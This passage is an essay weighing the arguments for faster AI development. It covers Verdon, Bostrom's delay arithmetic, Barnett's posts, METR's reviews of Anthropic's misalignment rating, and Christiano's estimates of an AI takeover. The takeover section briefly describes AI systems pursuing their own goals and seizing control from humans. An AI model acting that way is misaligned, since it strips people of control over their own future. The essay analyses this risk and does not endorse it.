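By 2026 Verdon was keener to talk to his opponents. He recorded the Manifold interview at a Berkeley conference full of them, for a documentary called *Machine God*. The host, physicist Steve Hsu, asked him what he would say to someone who is "wedded to this ape body" and thinks nothing could make up for the loss of humanity.

Verdon answered that evolution had given people this preference, and that he understood it but took a wider view. He expected some humans to stay as they are and eventually die out, some to change their own biology, and some to merge with machines, while some machines would have no connection to humans. He was "at peace" with all of these outcomes. He hoped for a symbiosis between humans and AI. He thought today's systems had little interest in their own survival, although he accepted that people could build systems with such an interest.

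He opposes a single machine god. In his view, the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI capabilities, which would let one company or country dominate the rest. He therefore favours open-source AI, and he accused Anthropic of being obsessed with building a "singleton", one AI more powerful than all others. His opposition to a single god is not a promise that humans will stay in charge, and people who cheer for AI because they want to live longer might reasonably ask for that promise.

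That November, Verdon's dislike of Anthropic led him to sign the same statement as Émile Torres, one of accelerationism's best-known critics, who wrote the Truthdig essay on e/acc. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that "The MisAnthropic Statement" appeared shortly before the company's planned stock market listing. The statement says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it, has weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for rules that suit itself. It urges people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, promoted the statement and said that several safety groups agreed with it in private but were afraid of losing funding if they signed.

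Dellinger thinks the wording was vague enough for almost anyone to accept. The signatories didn't agree on a remedy. Many of them wanted Anthropic to take safety more seriously, while Verdon feared that it would use safety rules to hold back its competitors. He also blamed the company for the removal of Jensen Huang as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, but no public evidence supports the accusation.

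Signing was consistent with what Verdon had been saying since 2022, when he and his friends first complained about giving a few "hall monitors" control of civilisation. He cares who controls AI as well as how fast it advances. Someone who only wants faster AI would have less reason to sign, since Anthropic's models are among the most advanced.

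## Do the arguments for faster AI hold up?

People who want faster AI usually argue that more people will die if it is delayed, that someone will build it anyway, or that abundance would free everyone from having to work. The argument about deaths is the strongest. Anyone can check it with simple arithmetic, but the result depends on how much safer a delay would make AI, which nobody knows.

### The deaths a delay would cost

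In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, each year without it would mean up to 62 million preventable deaths. A patient who refuses the surgery is still in danger, unlike someone who refuses to play Russian roulette, the comparison critics often prefer.

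A delay also gives researchers time to make AI safer. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a one-year delay saves as many lives as it costs if it cuts the chance of extinction by

62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76%

or 0.76 percentage points. If a year of safety work brought the risk down from 10% to 9%, the delay would be worth it. If the risk only fell to 9.5%, it wouldn't.

This assumes that AI would immediately prevent all deaths, that every life counts equally, and that future generations don't count. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, a year's delay would lead to 31 million preventable deaths, and the break-even point would fall to 0.38 points. Even if new treatments took ten years to reach everybody, a one-year delay would push the whole rollout back by a year, and so would still lead to about a year's worth of preventable deaths.

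Counting years of life instead of lives can change the answer more, because most people who die are old. If they would otherwise have lived another ten years, and the average person alive today has 40 left, the break-even point falls to about 0.19 points. But if AI cured ageing as well as disease, an 80-year-old would have nearly as much to gain as a 20-year-old, and the figure would go back up to about 0.76.

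Bostrom does assume a cure for ageing. In his model everyone gets the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between superintelligence now and never, and x were the chance that it killed everybody immediately, building it would raise life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If AI raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

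The 97% figure is less persuasive than it looks. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. A plan certain to kill 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would therefore pass the same test, though hardly anyone would accept it.

In practice people can also choose to wait a while. In Bostrom's model of waiting, the chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and safety work reduces it at a steady rate r, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). The best time to launch is

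t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. If the result is negative, the best time is now. With a starting risk of 20%, and safety work that removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of about 3.2 years.

But a death rate of 1 in 40 is too high for judging short delays. It implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom chose it because it gives people 40 more years on average, but the model applies the same rate at every age, whereas real people mostly die old. With the real death rate, the wait in the example rises to about 8.5 years. The correct wait is slightly shorter, because the death rate will rise as the people now alive get older. Bostrom's general finding, that the best delay is usually less than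 ten years, still holds. But much of the disagreement over a pause is about the difference between three years and eight.

Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters. Researchers can learn most once they have the actual system to test, so he suggests moving quickly until it exists and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Citing him in support of "Accelerate!" without mentioning the pause would leave out part of his proposal.

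The best timing also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want AI sooner. Selfish decision-makers may want it sooner still. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who mainly value their own survival should be willing to accept higher risks.

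### Do future people count?

Including future generations changes the answer far more than anything else. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if humanity could one day settle the galaxies around us, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. That is a reason for speed, but avoiding extinction matters far more, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few years loses only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would end. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

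Bostrom hasn't changed sides. He already acknowledged in his 2003 essay that someone who cares only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, and his 2026 paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence* works out what that view implies without claiming that it is the whole of ethics. One reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper describes the view as possibly "a component in a more plausible complex view". Even people who think only of those now alive may want more than years of life, such as for their children to be happy or for the world not to end.

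In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI might kill him before he reaches 65, so age doesn't make everyone more impatient for faster AI.

### Matthew Barnett's case for acceleration

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett (2026) argues that nobody can predict how a policy will affect the world over billions of years. Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, therefore focuses on benefits to people alive today, such as faster medical progress and greater prosperity.

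He also thinks *Astronomical Waste* doesn't apply to AI. An asteroid that wiped out humanity might leave nobody to settle the galaxy, but AIs that wiped out humanity could settle it themselves. In his view, the loss would be eight billion lives, not the whole future. Another of his posts, *The standard case for delaying AI*, argues that this case depends on assumptions that aren't strictly utilitarian, in particular a preference for humans over AIs. His reasoning is unlikely to reassure people who hope AI will cure their illness, since they would be among the eight billion killed.

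Charlie Guthmann replied that people's values don't disappear when they die, and that one can care whether future minds are happy or tortured. Guthmann also doubted that the distant future is so unpredictable. Someone who knew five million years ago that humans were coming couldn't have predicted much about chimpanzees, Guthmann argued, but might have guessed that humans would dominate them and that there would be fewer chimpanzees.

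Barnett would accept a one-year delay in exchange for a ten-point cut in the risk of extinction, but not a ten-year delay for a single point. The break-even calculation supports both judgments. Ten points is about 13 times the cut needed to justify a one-year delay, while a ten-year delay would need about 7.6 points. (He says a decade's delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths, but at the current rate the figure would be about 620 million.) A supporter of a pause could also agree with both judgments. The disagreement is over how much a pause would reduce the risk.

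Barnett thinks delaying AI would bring very little benefit. He considers the risk of extinction very low, and he points out that planes, elevators and anaesthesia became safer because people used them and fixed what went wrong. Like e/acc's case for many experiments, this argument assumes that people survive the failures.

Another commenter, titotal, agreed that people learn by using a technology but thought this was a reason for gradual progress, because sudden change is harder to adapt to. titotal also asked Barnett how fast AI should be going, a question the cheer also leaves open. Guy Raveh suggested speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, while slowing down large language models.

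Barnett answered Raveh that better medical AI wouldn't be enough. More money for medical research in 1925 wouldn't have made MRI scanners widespread, because they also depended on other industries, such as large plants for making liquid helium. He expects far more from general-purpose agents that can replace human workers in many jobs, and he accepts that what makes them useful also makes them dangerous. If he is right, speeding up cures substantially would also speed up the danger.

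### What the 2026 evidence bears on

The evidence that AI can speed up research looks much stronger than it did a year ago. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, mentions hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. This supports only part of the argument that faster AI would save lives, because a new drug, unlike a checked proof, still has to go through clinical trials and reach patients. For that reason, Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates.

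Other evidence concerns Barnett's premise that the risk is low. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the dangers of its own models. The company raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its makers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the rating was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

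So METR's review is a reason not to worry much about last summer's models, but it's a bad reason to build stronger ones quickly, since the older models' limited abilities kept the risk low. It also weakens Barnett's argument that today's models behave well because they are well aligned. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

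A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Paul Christiano's warning that month was about the systems that come next. Christiano used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, and he recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Speaking as a private citizen in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps a third if development doesn't slow. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a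 longer-term estimate, which assumes the companies take no proactive steps.

These figures are one expert's judgement, and a takeover isn't the same as extinction. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" as humans do now. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Suppose a year's delay cut the risk of a takeover from 10% to 9%. If a takeover would kill everyone, the delay would be worth it. If it would kill half of humanity on average, the delay would save the equivalent of only 0.5 points, less than the 0.76 needed to justify it. The 10% figure also estimates the total risk, whereas the calculation depends on how much a delay would reduce that risk.

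### "Someone will build it anyway"

Barnett thinks supporters of delay have to show that they aren't merely postponing an "inevitable transition to an AI-controlled world". Bostrom's more practical worry is that if careful developers stop, the work may move to less scrupulous companies, less cooperative countries or secret military projects. A pause could then make AI more dangerous as well as delay it.

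This is a serious objection to a badly designed pause, but it doesn't fit well with the argument about lives. One company's pause can delay cures, and so cause deaths, only if others wouldn't build superintelligence just as soon. In that case the pause has slowed the whole field, and the outcome was less inevitable than claimed. Likewise, a company that speeds up saves lives only if others wouldn't have got there at the same time.

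A pause may also need fewer people to agree than "someone will build it" suggests. Constantin reports that Christiano told Patel a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted one. He thinks the companies should stop improving their training algorithms now, because the algorithms would be easy to steal. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into both companies' systems, and that fixing the security would take months, possibly a year. If he is right, racing ahead also helps the rivals that the racers fear. He admits that few people share his view.

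One objection to pausing is that competitors wouldn't wait. Bostrom thinks it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months, so a company that paused alone would soon lose it. But a three-month pause would need to cut the risk by only about 0.19 points to be worthwhile. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. He also suggests that the United States and China could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the data centres were idle.

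Bostrom would wait to stop until there is a nearly finished system to test, but Christiano fears that stopping that late would be very risky, because someone could steal the system and carry on without the precautions.

### Would abundance end forced work?

Bostrom argues that people with hard lives could reasonably accept more risk for a chance of great abundance, and Barnett expects AI agents to make the world far richer by doing people's jobs. Neither promises that work would become optional, but many enthusiasts conclude that it would. They reason that if machines can make everything, nobody should have to take a job they hate in order to eat.

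The stakes could be even larger than in the argument about lives. Suppose AI didn't lengthen anyone's life but made every year twice as good. The average person's remaining 40 years would then be worth 80 of today's years, and a one-year delay would take away one of those 80. When the risk is small, the delay would have to cut it by about 1.25 percentage points to be worthwhile.

But this only works if the abundance reaches everyone. People take jobs they hate because they need wages, even in countries that already produce plenty. AI agents that replace workers would increase production but take away those workers' wages. Whether the workers ended up free to do what they like or just poor would depend on who owned the machines and what governments did with the proceeds. Users of r/singularity have been arguing about this, and faster AI would leave less time to settle it.

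Supporters of speed can reply that a richer society can more easily pay everyone an income. Barnett also doubts that the world would be better off in the long run if Britain had industrialised more cautiously. He may be right, but his own case rests on the interests of people alive now, and many of the textile workers who lost their livelihoods in the 1810s didn't live to see the benefits.
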